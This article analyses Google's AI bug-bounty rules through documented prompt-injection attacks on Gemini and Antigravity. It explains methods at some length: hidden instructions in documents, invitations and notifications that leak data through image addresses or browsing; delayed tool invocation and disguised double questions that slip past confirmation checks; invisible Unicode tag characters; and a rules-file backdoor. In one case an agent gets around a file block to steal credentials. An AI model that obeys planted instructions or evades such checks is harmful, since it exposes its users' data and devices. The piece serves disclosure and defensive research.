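The next increase, from $5,000 for the memory to $15,000 for the private mail, is the biggest in the AI VRP. A planted memory can be a step towards a leak, so a researcher who has planted one has a strong reason to test whether it can also send data out of their own test account. They don't have to delay the report to do this, because under the main programme's rules the panel is willing to reconsider a reward given new information, such as a chain of bugs or a revised attack scenario.

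The report might earn less than the table suggests if Gemini asks the victim before sending the mail. Asking would lower the attack's probability under the old system, and the victim's approval could rule out a reward under the new one.

The two systems differ most in how they reward the attack that unlocks a door. Under the Abuse VRP, the panel would probably have rated its impact as serious, but the attack has several prerequisites. The victim must have a smart lock that Gemini can control, and a burglar must be nearby and know which house it is. Google also counted the number of users at risk as part of impact, and fewer people have smart locks than email. The door attack might therefore have earned less than the one that steals mail, but under the AI VRP it earns $5,000 more.

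The product tier could change that again. Google Home isn't among the flagship products that SecurityWeek and McDade list. The maximum is $20,000 if the panel treats the unlocked door as a flaw in the Gemini app, but only $10,000, less than for the mail, if the panel treats it as a flaw in a lowest-tier AI integration. A researcher should probably explain in the report which product accepted the instruction and which carried it out.

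### What happened to probability

With the AI VRP's table, a researcher can estimate the maximum reward before starting work, using just the harm they hope to cause and the product they plan to test. Under the older system, they also had to guess how the panel would rate probability, which depended partly on defences that outsiders couldn't see. Google said the dedicated programme gives researchers more clarity on scope and reward amounts, and this seems right for the amounts.

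The change could also save the panel some work. Google warned that abuse reports might take longer to assess because its staff had to investigate how a real attack would happen and what would motivate the attackers. A panel that starts from the harm can skip some of those questions.

The disadvantage is that researchers have less information to use in disputing a low reward. A researcher who learned that Google had rated an attack's probability as low could reply that the attacker didn't need prior access, or that the victim would never notice. If the AI panel pays $5,000 for a leak with a maximum reward of $15,000, the researcher can't tell why from the table and has to hope that the panel explains.

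The table also sets the same maximum reward for attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. An email that leaks a victim's data as soon as they ask Gemini what is in their inbox is much more dangerous than a file that the victim has to find, open and ask about. Both count as sensitive data exfiltration, which has a maximum reward of $15,000. The number of people at risk is no longer a separate factor either, except that flagship products tend to have more users.

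Google could have kept the conditions of an attack visible, as it does in its Cloud VRP. That program groups rewards partly by whether the attack needs any interaction or relationship with the victim, so a researcher can see how much an extra condition lowers the reward.

### When the victim has to do something

Probability still affects rewards, most obviously when an attack needs the victim's help.

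The main programme has the most exact rule. If an attack requires significant victim interaction, the panel lowers the reward by a fixed step, for example from $5,000 to $3,133.70. It can lower the reward another step if the attacker needs prior access to something of the victim's, and another if it considers the flaw unexploitable in practice. In one of Google's examples, the reward for a web flaw that can be exploited only after a million requests drops from $500 to $200, then rises to $300 because the report is exceptional. Google usually pays nothing for a flaw that needs exceedingly unlikely interaction, such as a victim typing the attacker's code into Google Maps and then double-clicking an error message.

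Google has said that the AI VRP uses the main programme's multipliers, but it may not use the same fixed steps. An attack counts as context manipulation only if it works without significant interaction by the user, according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. A planted memory that needs too much help from the victim could therefore lose the whole $5,000 reward, whereas the main programme would only have reduced it.

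Almost every indirect prompt injection needs the victim to do something, even if it is only asking Gemini a question. It would make little sense to count such a request as significant interaction, because people use Gemini to summarise files and email. Researchers often call an attack "zero-click" if it needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use. A lower rating is much easier to justify if the victim must copy a strange sentence into the chat or approve an action that Gemini has clearly described.

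Many cases fall between normal and unusual use. Opening a file from a colleague is normal, but opening one from a stranger and asking Gemini to summarise it is a little less so. A researcher can help their case by choosing a realistic scenario, such as an invoice sent to an accounts department, and listing everything the victim has to do. If an accountant does all of those things every day, the panel has less reason to lower the reward.

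### What "S2" means

Labels beginning with S mean different things in different Google reward programmes. In the AI VRP, S2 is the category for sensitive data exfiltration. In the main programme's reward table, S2a, S2b and S2c are logic flaws that leak information or bypass significant security controls, and the final letter depends on how sensitive the affected data or system is. The Cloud VRP has its own rows, with labels such as S0b and S0c.

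Google's issue tracker also gives each bug a priority from P0 to P4 and a severity from S0 to S4, with 0 the most urgent or severe. An "S2" in the tracker means roughly medium severity, not a category of harm as in the AI VRP's table, so a data leak could be S2 in the table and S1 in the tracker.

None of these labels is a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many companies use to compare flaws on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most severe. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, including whether the attacker needs existing privileges, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A published formula then turns the answers into a number, so anyone can check the score.

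Google's S labels have no such formula, and a lower number means a more severe flaw. An S2 flaw is therefore more serious than a score of 2 out of 10 would suggest. In February 2025, the main programme offered $50,000 for an S2a flaw on its most sensitive domains.

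## What accepted reports proved

Between 2023 and 2026, security researchers published detailed accounts of several attacks on Gemini that Google confirmed and fixed. Google paid rewards for reports of at least three of them. For the others, a confirmation or fix shows that Google took the attack seriously, but not that the panel rewarded the report.

Most of the researchers filed their reports before the AI VRP opened in October 2025, so Google judged those reports under its older rules. Google's 2023 criteria did not list the most common harm in these cases, an injection that leaks a victim's private data. Google presumably accepted the reports of such leaks under its catch-all criterion.

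### Leaks through images and links

In September 2023, Google let Bard, the assistant it later renamed Gemini, read users' email and documents. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, soon used this access to leak a conversation. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that starts with a shared document containing an instruction. When the victim brings the document into a chat, Bard follows the instruction and copies words from the conversation into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the words to the attacker without the victim clicking anything.

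Google let Bard's page load images only from a list of trusted addresses, which should have prevented the leak. But the list included Google addresses where outsiders can run their own small programs, and Rehberger used one to collect the leaked text. A post on Simon Willison's Weblog, *Hacking Google Bard*, called this the first reported prompt injection against Bard's new access to personal files.

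Rehberger reported the leak on 19 September, and Google confirmed the fix a month later. Google had not changed the list of trusted addresses, and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that Google was now keeping data out of the image addresses. A filter like that would block this leak without stopping Bard from following instructions in a document.

Two other researchers, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, independently found nearly the same leak and used it to extract email. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) reported that Google paid $20,000 for it at a live hacking event, plus $1,337 for the event's third "coolest" bug. Carta seems to have typed the instruction into the chat instead of planting it in an email. Google already knew that Bard read messages from strangers, so it was probably willing to assume that an attacker could deliver the instruction that way.

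Google paid nothing for a similar image leak in Colab, its online tool for writing and running code, according to Embrace The Red. At the time, Gemini in Colab didn't read the user's notebook, so an attacker had no obvious place to hide an instruction. Rehberger expected Google to add this ability and reported the leak early. Google fixed the leak, and Gemini later gained the ability to read notebooks.

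Leaks through images appeared again in 2025, this time in Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI assistants for companies. Researchers at Noma Security named their attack GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the steps. An outsider shares a document, or sends an email or calendar invitation, containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later runs an ordinary search, Gemini retrieves the planted item, searches the company data it can access for sensitive terms, and puts the results into an image address.

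Sasi Levi of Noma told TechNadu that the team had extracted "lengthy emails" and had not checked how much an attacker could take at once. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that Noma calls the attack zero-click because a routine search is enough to trigger it. The employee doesn't have to open the planted item.

Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025, on the day it found the flaw. Google confirmed receipt in August and had fixed the flaw by the time Noma published its account on 8 December. Google did much more than add a filter. It separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness, and changed how both retrieve data.

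Google had by then blocked leaks through images in the ordinary Gemini app, according to *The Trifecta*, the security company Tenable's account of three flaws it found in Gemini products. Evidently, a leak blocked in one product could still work in another.

One of Tenable's three attacks leaked a victim's data through a link. Gemini could use people's search history to tailor its answers. Tenable built a web page that secretly added searches to a visitor's history, and Gemini treated those searches as instructions. Gemini then offered the victim a link whose address contained their location and the information it had saved about them.

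This attack worked only if the victim visited the page, later talked to Gemini and clicked the link. Requiring a click didn't disqualify the report. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* records that Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025 and that Google awarded a bounty on 10 April. Google removed the immediate risk by going back to an earlier model.

Another of the three was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps developers run services on Google Cloud. Anyone who sends a request to a public web service can leave some text in its log. Tenable put an instruction in a log entry this way, and when a mock victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary included a phishing link. In response, Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable.

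Tenable also suggested that the same attack could make Gemini list a company's cloud resources and leak the list, but it demonstrated only the phishing link. That difference might matter more under the AI VRP, because a link in a summary may not meet the conditions for phishing enablement, while a leaked list of private resources would be much easier to categorize.

### Leaks through Gemini's own tools

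Tenable's third attack used Gemini's browsing tool, which fetches web pages, instead of an image or link. Tenable got the tool to request a page from Tenable's own server with the mock victim's saved information in the address. Gemini had refused an earlier version of the request as suspicious, but the final version worked without showing the victim anything unusual. Tenable found the private data in the request that reached its server.

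A record of the data on the receiving server is strong evidence of a leak because it shows that the data left. A screenshot of a Gemini message saying that the data was sent proves little, since a language model can produce such a message without sending anything.

Tenable reported the browsing flaw on 16 April 2025. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google classified it as an abuse risk the next day, rated its severity S2 on 5 June and awarded a bounty on 12 June. The S2 must be the severity in Google's issue tracker, since the AI VRP's table did not exist yet. Google fixed the flaw on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that it could no longer reproduce the attack.

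Google also labelled the search history flaw an abuse risk within a day. It paid for both reports, though researchers could easily mistake the label for a polite rejection. The speed of payment seems to be a poor guide to severity. Google took six days to reward the search flaw, which Tenable rated medium, and 57 days to reward the browsing flaw, which Tenable rated high. It gave Tenable details of the search fix only on 25 July, 15 weeks after paying for the report.

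The security company Miggo found a way to leak data using only Google Calendar. An attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its description, and the victim later asks Gemini about their schedule. In an example from Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini replied that a time slot was free, but it had also created a new event and written a summary of the victim's private meetings in its description.

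The attacker could read the summary if they could see the new event, which Miggo said was the case in many company calendars. A report that left out this condition would have overstated the attack. Where the condition holds, defences against suspicious links and images don't help, because the attack can happen entirely within Google's services.

Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw before Miggo published them on 19 January 2026. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Google added new protections. Under the current rules, the attack could count as a rogue action, because it changes the victim's calendar, or as sensitive data exfiltration. The leak is the more obvious harm, since an unwanted event is easy to delete.

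### Control of homes and phones

Some injections cause harm by making Gemini operate home devices. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, then opened the windows in the user's apartment when the user thanked it. In other versions of the attack, it switched on the boiler or the lights.

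The delay got around one of Google's controls. Google had designed Gemini so that the part that reads the calendar could not directly start the part that controls the home. The instruction therefore took effect only after the user's next reply, which Gemini treated as permission.

The team, which included Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, used similar invitations to delete a calendar event, start a Zoom call that showed the user on video, and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They listed 14 threats in all, including a few that they inferred from these results but did not demonstrate, such as an email that spreads itself to the victim's contacts.

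They also scored how likely each attack was. They rated six factors from 0 to 3, with 3 the most favourable to the attacker, and took the average. A typical calendar attack scored:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs ordinary computing skills |
| Opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
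| Preparation | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The victim makes a common request |

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and the team called anything 2.4 or higher "very likely". Phishing scored 0 for user interaction because the victim must also type in their details, so its average fell to about 2.2, or "likely".

The averages measure how easy an attack is to attempt, since none of the six factors is its success rate. The scores also leave out some conditions that a panel would probably consider, such as whether the victim's calendar is set to show invitations automatically or, for an attack that opens a window, whether the victim has one that Gemini can control. Still, a list like this gives a panel more information than a claim that an attack is easy.

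Nassi and colleagues sent Google a detailed report and videos through its bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the team online in March. It then required users to confirm more kinds of risky action, improved its checks on links and added a classifier to detect malicious instructions. It tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations.

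In its statement for the paper, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although it had seen them on video. It probably meant that nobody had used them against real users. Google also said that the team had reported the attacks through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, but in February AI reports still came under the Abuse VRP.

The window attack closely resembles Google's later example of a rogue action, unlocking a door, although Google may have chosen that example for other reasons.

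Yair later looked for a way around the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks that arrive in message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Gemini's voice assistant can read these notifications aloud. The old delayed instruction now failed every time. Google's software seemed to check whether the user's "yes" made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question, so Yair made Gemini ask two questions at once, worded so that the user noticed only the harmless one. When the user answered it, the software treated the answer as approval for the other.

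With this method, Yair could open windows and start video calls again. Yair also made lasting changes, which the earlier attacks had failed to do. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. The false name is harmless, but it shows that an attacker could store something worse.

SafeBreach reported these attacks on 17 August 2025. Google acknowledged the vulnerabilities and confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its classifier had mitigated them. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. The case partly answers whether a victim has approved an action if the attacker disguised it. Google treated the disguise as a flaw to fix, but this doesn't establish how much the panel would pay for reporting it.

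### The common pattern

These cases differ a lot in how the instruction reached Gemini, but in nearly all of them Gemini did something beyond writing text.

| Case | Where the instruction was | What caused the harm | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard conversation leak | Shared document | Image address | Brought the document into a chat |
| Search history | Searches added by a web page | Link | Visited the page, used Gemini, clicked the link |
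| Cloud Assist | Log entry | Phishing link | Asked about the log, then would have to follow the link |
| Browsing tool | Any content Gemini would obey | Request to an outside server | Depends on where the attacker put the instruction |
| GeminiJack | Document, email or invitation | Image address | Ran a routine search |
| Calendar invitations | Invitation title | Home controls and phone apps | Asked about events, then replied |
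| Notifications | Incoming message | Home controls, phone apps and memory | Asked about messages, then said "yes" |
| Miggo's invitation | Invitation description | New calendar event | Asked about their schedule |

A successful report seems to need a victim other than the attacker, a channel that sends data out or a tool that causes harm, and a demonstration that Google can reproduce. The pancake recipe arguably has a victim, and anyone can reproduce it, but it doesn't send out data or trigger a tool.

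Most of Google's fixes also restricted the channel or tool, such as images, links, browsing or device control. The classifier that stopped the notification attacks is the clearest exception.

The pattern is probably a better guide to what a report must include than to what guarantees a reward. Security companies choose which findings to publish, and stolen emails attract more attention than a minor bug. Google may have declined other reports with all three elements, for example because someone had already reported the same route.

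### A checklist for a report

In the rules for its main programme, Google asks researchers to fully demonstrate a flaw's impact. The rules use the example of cross-site scripting, a conventional flaw that lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser. Researchers traditionally proved it by making a small message box appear, but Google asks them to show what an attacker could do with the flaw. Similarly, making Gemini produce a pancake recipe shows that a prompt injection works without showing what an attacker could do with it.

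The accepted cases suggest that a report about Gemini should include the following:

1. **The harm, in one sentence.** This should come first.
2. **The way in.** The report should say where the attacker puts the instruction and what access they need to put it there.
3. **The victim's actions.** These include every request, click and reply, along with any settings that the attack depends on.
4. **The tool or outgoing channel.** The report should name the product that read the instruction and the one that carried it out, if they differ.
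5. **Proof of the result.** For a leak, this might be the record on the receiving server. For a rogue action, it might be the changed calendar or a video of the device.
6. **Any warning or request for confirmation.** The panel needs to know exactly what the victim saw and agreed to.
7. **The conditions of the test.** These include the date, the app, the model version if Gemini shows it, and how many attempts succeeded.
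8. **The shortest steps that work.** Google's *Help us quickly reproduce the bug* advises researchers to repeat the attack by following their own description, which helps them notice anything they left out.

The steps matter because the engineer may know the product less well than the researcher. In the main programme, Google says a short working demonstration is worth more than a video explaining the consequences. For prompt injection it makes sense to send both, because a video can show that the attack worked once even if it fails when the engineer tries it.

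### When the attack works only sometimes

Google Cloud points out that traditional web applications typically give the same output for the same input. Gemini may not, so an engineer can follow a correct report exactly and still fail to reproduce the problem.

Suppose an attack works one time in five. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so an engineer who stops after three attempts is slightly more likely than not to conclude that it doesn't work. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89%.

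TianPan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) proposes that bounty programmes ask for a success rate over at least 20 attempts, the exact model version and settings, and a transcript of at least one full success. This is a commentator's suggestion, not a Google rule, but researchers can still follow it. An engineer who reads that an attack worked 12 times out of 50 knows to expect failures and roughly how many attempts to make.

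Even 50 attempts give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If 12 succeed, the measured rate is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. When a researcher checks a fix, an attack that fails 20 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 14%. If Google changes the model between the report and the engineer's test, the original rate may no longer apply, so it is worth recording the date and version.

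An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. An attacker can easily send the same email to thousands of people, so an injection that works one time in 20 could affect many of them. A low success rate matters more when the attacker has only one chance at a particular victim, or when each failure shows the victim a strange message. Researchers should state in the report which situation applies.

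### Testing without real victims

Researchers can meet all these requirements without touching a stranger's data. Nassi and colleagues used only their own Gemini accounts, windows and boiler in their attacks, and Tenable used a mock victim. A researcher can fill a mock victim's account with invented emails and meetings, each containing a distinctive phrase to look for on the attacker's side.

Google recommends creating an account just for testing, because its systems may disable an account that behaves like an attacker's, and Google can't guarantee to restore it. A fresh victim account also helps when testing prompt injection, because Gemini's saved information and earlier conversations can affect its answers. An attack that works in a researcher's everyday account may depend on something a real victim wouldn't have.

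One of SafeBreach's attacks needed a trusted website that redirected visitors to a Zoom call. The company set up the test phone so that its site's address led to a server it controlled, and left the public website unchanged. A report should disclose this substitution, because the panel has to decide whether a real attacker could arrange the same redirect.

Researchers need permission for tests that could slow or stop a service for other people, even when testing from their own accounts. At the 2023 live event, Carta's team found that a single request could make a Google Cloud server work much harder than it should. They asked Google's engineers before testing further, then showed that one request could keep the server busy for 109 seconds.

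## Reports Google declined or rated low

In most of the reports that Google turned away, the worst Gemini did was tell its user something false. The exception is Antigravity, through which researchers stole credentials and ran their own code. Google replied that it already knew about such attacks. Most of what is public about Google's reasons comes from replies that researchers chose to quote, so its side is probably incomplete.

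### A false password warning

Martin and Yeung (2024) showed in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* how a stranger could change Gemini's answers in three Workspace products. They emailed themselves an instruction in white text. When they asked Gemini about a holiday itinerary, it replied that the user's password had been compromised and gave a lookalike Google address for changing it. In Slides, they put an instruction in the speaker notes, and Gemini replaced its summary with a short poem. In Drive, an instruction in one document changed Gemini's summary of a different one. This also worked with a document shared from a second account, after they gave it a name that matched the request.

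Martin and Yeung, who published through the security company HiddenLayer, concluded that an outsider could make Gemini display any message, and their tests support that fairly well. They didn't test whether anyone would believe the password warning, and none of the attacks took data out of an account.

Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". It told the researchers that it already knew about the Slides problem and that this was intended behaviour too. According to SecurityWeek, Google planned no fixes.

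Google's October 2023 criteria applied. The victim could not see the injection, as the criteria required, but it changed nothing in the victim's account. The researchers had a better argument under the line in the criteria about tools whose responses people use "to make decisions that directly affect victim users", because somebody who reads a password warning has to decide whether to act on it. Google's exclusion for misleading content did not fit, because a stranger had written the instruction.

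The researchers objected that nobody could rely on Gemini's answers if a shared file could rewrite them. The problem persisted well after their report. In July 2025, Mozilla's security research network 0din published an example of a very similar false warning in an email summary, according to Tom's Hardware.

### A false memory

Johann Rehberger told Google in December 2024 that a document could plant false facts in Gemini's memory, and published the finding the following February. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the test. Gemini summarised a document about Albert Einstein and offered to tell the user more. The document had also made Gemini write into its summary that it should save certain details if the user answered yes or no to the offer. Rehberger answered, and Gemini recorded that the user was 102 years old and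 thought the Earth was flat. It then gave the false age when asked.

Google had already restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools while it was reading untrusted material. The delay bypassed this restriction because Gemini treated the user's reply as a request to save the memory.

Rehberger argued that planted memories could influence a user's later decisions, but demonstrated only the false details. Google classed the problem as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, Google said the likelihood was low because the attack "relied on phishing or otherwise tricking the user" into summarising a malicious document, and the impact was low because Gemini's memory had only a limited effect.

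Both low ratings are defensible under the Abuse VRP's rules. The attack was less likely to succeed unnoticed because an attentive reader could have seen the planted condition in the middle of the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link when it saved something. The impact was limited because only paying subscribers had the memory feature at the time. Because both ratings were low, Google gave public credit for the report but no money.

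Rehberger conceded that the attack was partly social engineering, which means manipulating a person instead of breaking into a system. But Rehberger argued that it could still do significant harm to an individual, even if few people fell for it.

Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* traces the work on Gemini's automatic use of tools back to tests of Bard in November 2023, and Rehberger reported the delay more than a year before the memory attack. Techzine reports that Google restricted links to block the known way of leaking data, but then took no further steps against the delay itself. Google eventually seems to have dealt with the technique, after Nassi's team had used the same kind of delay to open windows and switch on a boiler.

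### Invisible text in a calendar invitation

Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported to Google on 18 September 2025 that Gemini followed instructions written in invisible text, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes "tag" characters that have no visible shape. An attacker can use them to write instructions that people can't see on the screen but that a language model may read and obey. Researchers call this ASCII smuggling.

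Markopoulos, who also writes as vict0ni, tried ASCII smuggling on calendar invitations. The victim's calendar showed an event called "Meeting", but hidden text made Gemini describe it as "Meeting. It is optional." Other hidden text replaced the description, the meeting link and the organiser, in one test with the name of a former US president. The victim did not need to accept the invitation. In another test, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, hidden text made Gemini recommend a possibly malicious website for discounted phones.

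FireTail's calendar and shopping tests only changed what Gemini told the user. FireTail also warned that hidden commands in an email could make Gemini search the inbox for sensitive information, turning phishing into an "autonomous data extraction tool". That may well be possible, but the tests did not show it.

Google took no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, answered that removing a route for social engineering does make users safer. FireTail had also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the hidden text by cleaning their input, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did not.

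Markopoulos filed the report under the 2023 criteria, but the refusal was easy to mistake for a decision under the new rules because Android Authority covered it on 8 October, two days after Google launched the AI VRP. The case for accepting the report depends on how one reads the line about decisions.

Google did not specify who has to make the decision. If the victim can be the one deciding, Markopoulos's demonstration fits well. An employee who hears that a meeting is optional may skip it, and one who hears that a senior manager organised it may click on the link. But people base decisions on almost everything Gemini tells them, so nearly any false summary would qualify under this reading. Google may instead have meant tools whose output feeds directly into a decision about somebody, such as software that ranks job applicants. The line would then not cover the invitation, because Gemini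 only described a meeting. The narrower reading seems more likely, but a researcher couldn't have known that from the published wording. None of Google's quoted replies to FireTail mentions the line.

Google does not appear to have announced a fix in 2026. In November 2025, Rehberger found that the newly released Gemini 3 was exceptionally good at following invisible instructions. In January, FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) described a related trick that hides words inside an emoji. Gemini obeyed the hidden words once the visible part of the prompt explained how to decode them, and Grok did so on a second attempt. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's model did not. This is weaker evidence than the calendar test, because the tester supplied both the hidden text and the decoding instructions and no other user was involved, but it suggests that Google was not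 yet removing hidden characters from prompts in general.

### Antigravity and the list of known issues

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on 18 November 2025. Researchers began reporting flaws almost immediately. Google then published a page of known issues. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* interpreted the page as a sign that the release had caught Google's security team off guard.

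Antigravity is based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed, and Rehberger had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May. In one of the new tests, instructions in a source file made the agent download and run a program. In others, the agent read secret keys from a project and sent them to an outside server. Willison quotes another researcher who reported an Antigravity flaw and learned that Google had flagged it as intended behaviour.

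Google's page had two entries. One covered data leaks through indirect prompt injection. The other covered attacks that made the agent run commands, but only if the user had allowed it to run some or all commands without asking. Google asked researchers to report any attack that worked with that permission off.

The security company Mindgard described such a case in *Forced Descent* (2025). If a developer opened a malicious project and sent the agent any message, even "hi", an instruction in the project's rules file made the agent alter a settings file that Antigravity reads whenever it starts. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command at every launch, even after the developer had removed and reinstalled it. Mindgard's command only wrote a harmless text file. The company's warning about ransomware was a safe inference, because the attacker could choose any command that the developer's account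 could run.

Google changed its response several times in a week:

| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 | Mindgard found the flaw and reported it |
| 21 | Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", writing that it already knew about the issue |
| 21 | Mindgard replied that the list did not cover its finding, and Google reopened the report |
| 25 | Google widened the entry on data leaks, and Mindgard published its account |
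| 25 | Google passed the report to the product team and sent it to the reward panel |

In its last message, Google wrote that the flaw seemed "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", subject to the panel's view. Mindgard's account, updated on 8 December, does not include a final decision.

By this time the AI VRP was open, and Google still excluded issues it knew about. Mindgard made two arguments against applying that exclusion. The first was that the attack was not a prompt injection, because Antigravity treats a project's rules as trusted instructions. This isn't very convincing, because a stranger wrote the rules, the agent followed them against the developer's interests, and Google's entries for known issues described more or less that. The second argument was much better, because the attack worked with automatic commands switched off, and Google had asked for reports of attacks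 that worked under exactly that setting.

Mindgard also complained that Google had edited the page without telling it. The edit expanded the entry on leaks from one method to "multiple vectors". Making this change during a dispute looks bad, but the new wording still described leaks, and Mindgard accepted that it did not cover a permanent backdoor.

Researchers have continued to test what the list covers. ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, cited Google's request for reports to argue that an agent should not be able to run code unprompted when Antigravity's secure mode is on. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* describes a later flaw, found by Pillar Security, that let a prompt injection get past Antigravity's highest security setting, which confines commands to a sandbox, an isolated area meant to protect the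 rest of the computer. In both cases the user had turned on a protection, and a warning about less cautious settings seems unlikely to cover its failure.

### When an attack is "only" social engineering

Google's answer to FireTail was more reasonable than much of the coverage suggested. Anyone can send an invitation containing a visible lie, and people will believe some of these lies. Blocking tag characters would also leave other ways to hide text. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* illustrated the story with one of them, white text on a white background, which the fix FireTail wanted would not have stopped. Google similarly excludes reports of email spoofing in Gmail from its main programme because it knows about the risk and is trying to filter out such messages.

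Ordinary phishing, though, gives the victim something to notice. A careful employee who opened Markopoulos's invitation in the calendar would see nothing wrong, then hear the false version from an assistant they had reason to trust. People can't learn to spot these characters, because they are invisible. Filtering them also seems fairly easy, since three competing assistants already blocked them and few legitimate invitations need them.

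Google has sometimes acted on attacks of this kind. After Tenable got Gemini Cloud Assist to include a phishing link in a log summary, Google stopped making such links clickable, though a victim could still read the false text.

The word "only" is the weak part of Google's reply. In Antigravity, Rehberger used invisible characters to make the agent download and run a program, which is much worse than a misleading meeting title. Embrace The Red argues that every product built on Gemini inherits the weakness because Google has not fixed it in the model. Google could fairly respond that FireTail had not demonstrated anything like this, and that rewards depend on what a report proves. That is a good reason to pay little or nothing for the report, but a much weaker one for not removing the invisible characters.

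### When the victim has to help

Google rated the memory attack as unlikely because the victim had to obtain a malicious document, ask Gemini to summarise it, answer Gemini's offer of more information and overlook the notice about a saved memory. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, only one in 16 would end up with a false memory.

However, the steps are not really independent. People upload documents to Gemini to have them summarised, and anyone interested enough to do that may well answer an offer to tell them more. In Rehberger's test, even answering "no" would have saved the memory. Rehberger thought it would probably not be difficult to keep a user talking. Users are also less likely to notice a planted condition as Gemini's answers get longer.

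The window attack by Nassi's team needed almost as much help, yet Google spent months on defences. The number of steps therefore can't fully explain why Google rated the memory attack so low. Google must also have believed that a false memory did little damage, and Rehberger disagreed most clearly on this point.

Raising one of the two ratings to medium would have earned Rehberger only $100 to $500 under the grid. A $1,337 reward required a medium rating on both or a high rating on one. His test planted only trivial details, so planting a more harmful memory was probably the easier way to reach the larger reward.

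### What Google means by intended behaviour

HiddenLayer had good reason to find the label odd. Google clearly does not intend Gemini to tell people that their passwords have been stolen. A Google help page about Workspace describes prompt injection as an attempt to get an "unintended or harmful response" from an AI tool, and Google trains its models on hostile examples to help them resist such attacks.

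The label makes more sense if it refers to the feature, since Google intends Gemini to read emails from strangers and use shared documents in its answers. The Abuse VRP's rules describe abuse risks in roughly these terms. On this reading, Google was telling HiddenLayer that it accepted some false answers as a consequence of the feature while it worked on better defences, though it would have been clearer to say so directly.

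Google may also use the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" loosely. Mindgard's report received that status, but Google wrote in the accompanying message that it already knew about the issue. A researcher is better off responding to the reason in the message, since the status may just be the closest option on a list.

Google's claim that a behaviour is intended is weakest where Google has documented the opposite. Antigravity's default settings were supposed to keep the agent from accessing files outside the project, but Mindgard showed the agent writing to one. HiddenLayer could not cite a similar setting, because Google had never promised that a Gemini summary would ignore instructions in the document.

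### When Google already knows

Google gains little from paying twice for the same information. A public list of known issues also saves researchers from spending days on a report that cannot earn anything. In Antigravity's case, Google's claim that it already knew about the flaws is quite believable, because Rehberger had disclosed similar ones in Windsurf months earlier. That prior knowledge helps justify Google's bounty decision, but not its decision to release the product.

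Researchers have a stronger complaint that Google described what it knew too broadly. The entry on leaks covered a whole class of attack, including methods nobody had yet reported. Elsewhere, Google treats each new injection route as a separate discovery, which would make little sense if knowing about one attack meant knowing about them all.

A broad entry can also keep useful details from reaching Google. In a test by the security company PromptArmor, a web page with instructions in one-point type led Antigravity's agent to collect credentials from a project. One of Google's settings blocked the agent from opening the file that held them, so the agent read it with a different command. It then sent the credentials through its browser to a site that Google allowed by default, even though anyone could use the site to record incoming data. The way around the file block and the site's place on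 the default list both look like specific mistakes that Google could correct. But *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* explains that PromptArmor didn't report the attack privately because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk.

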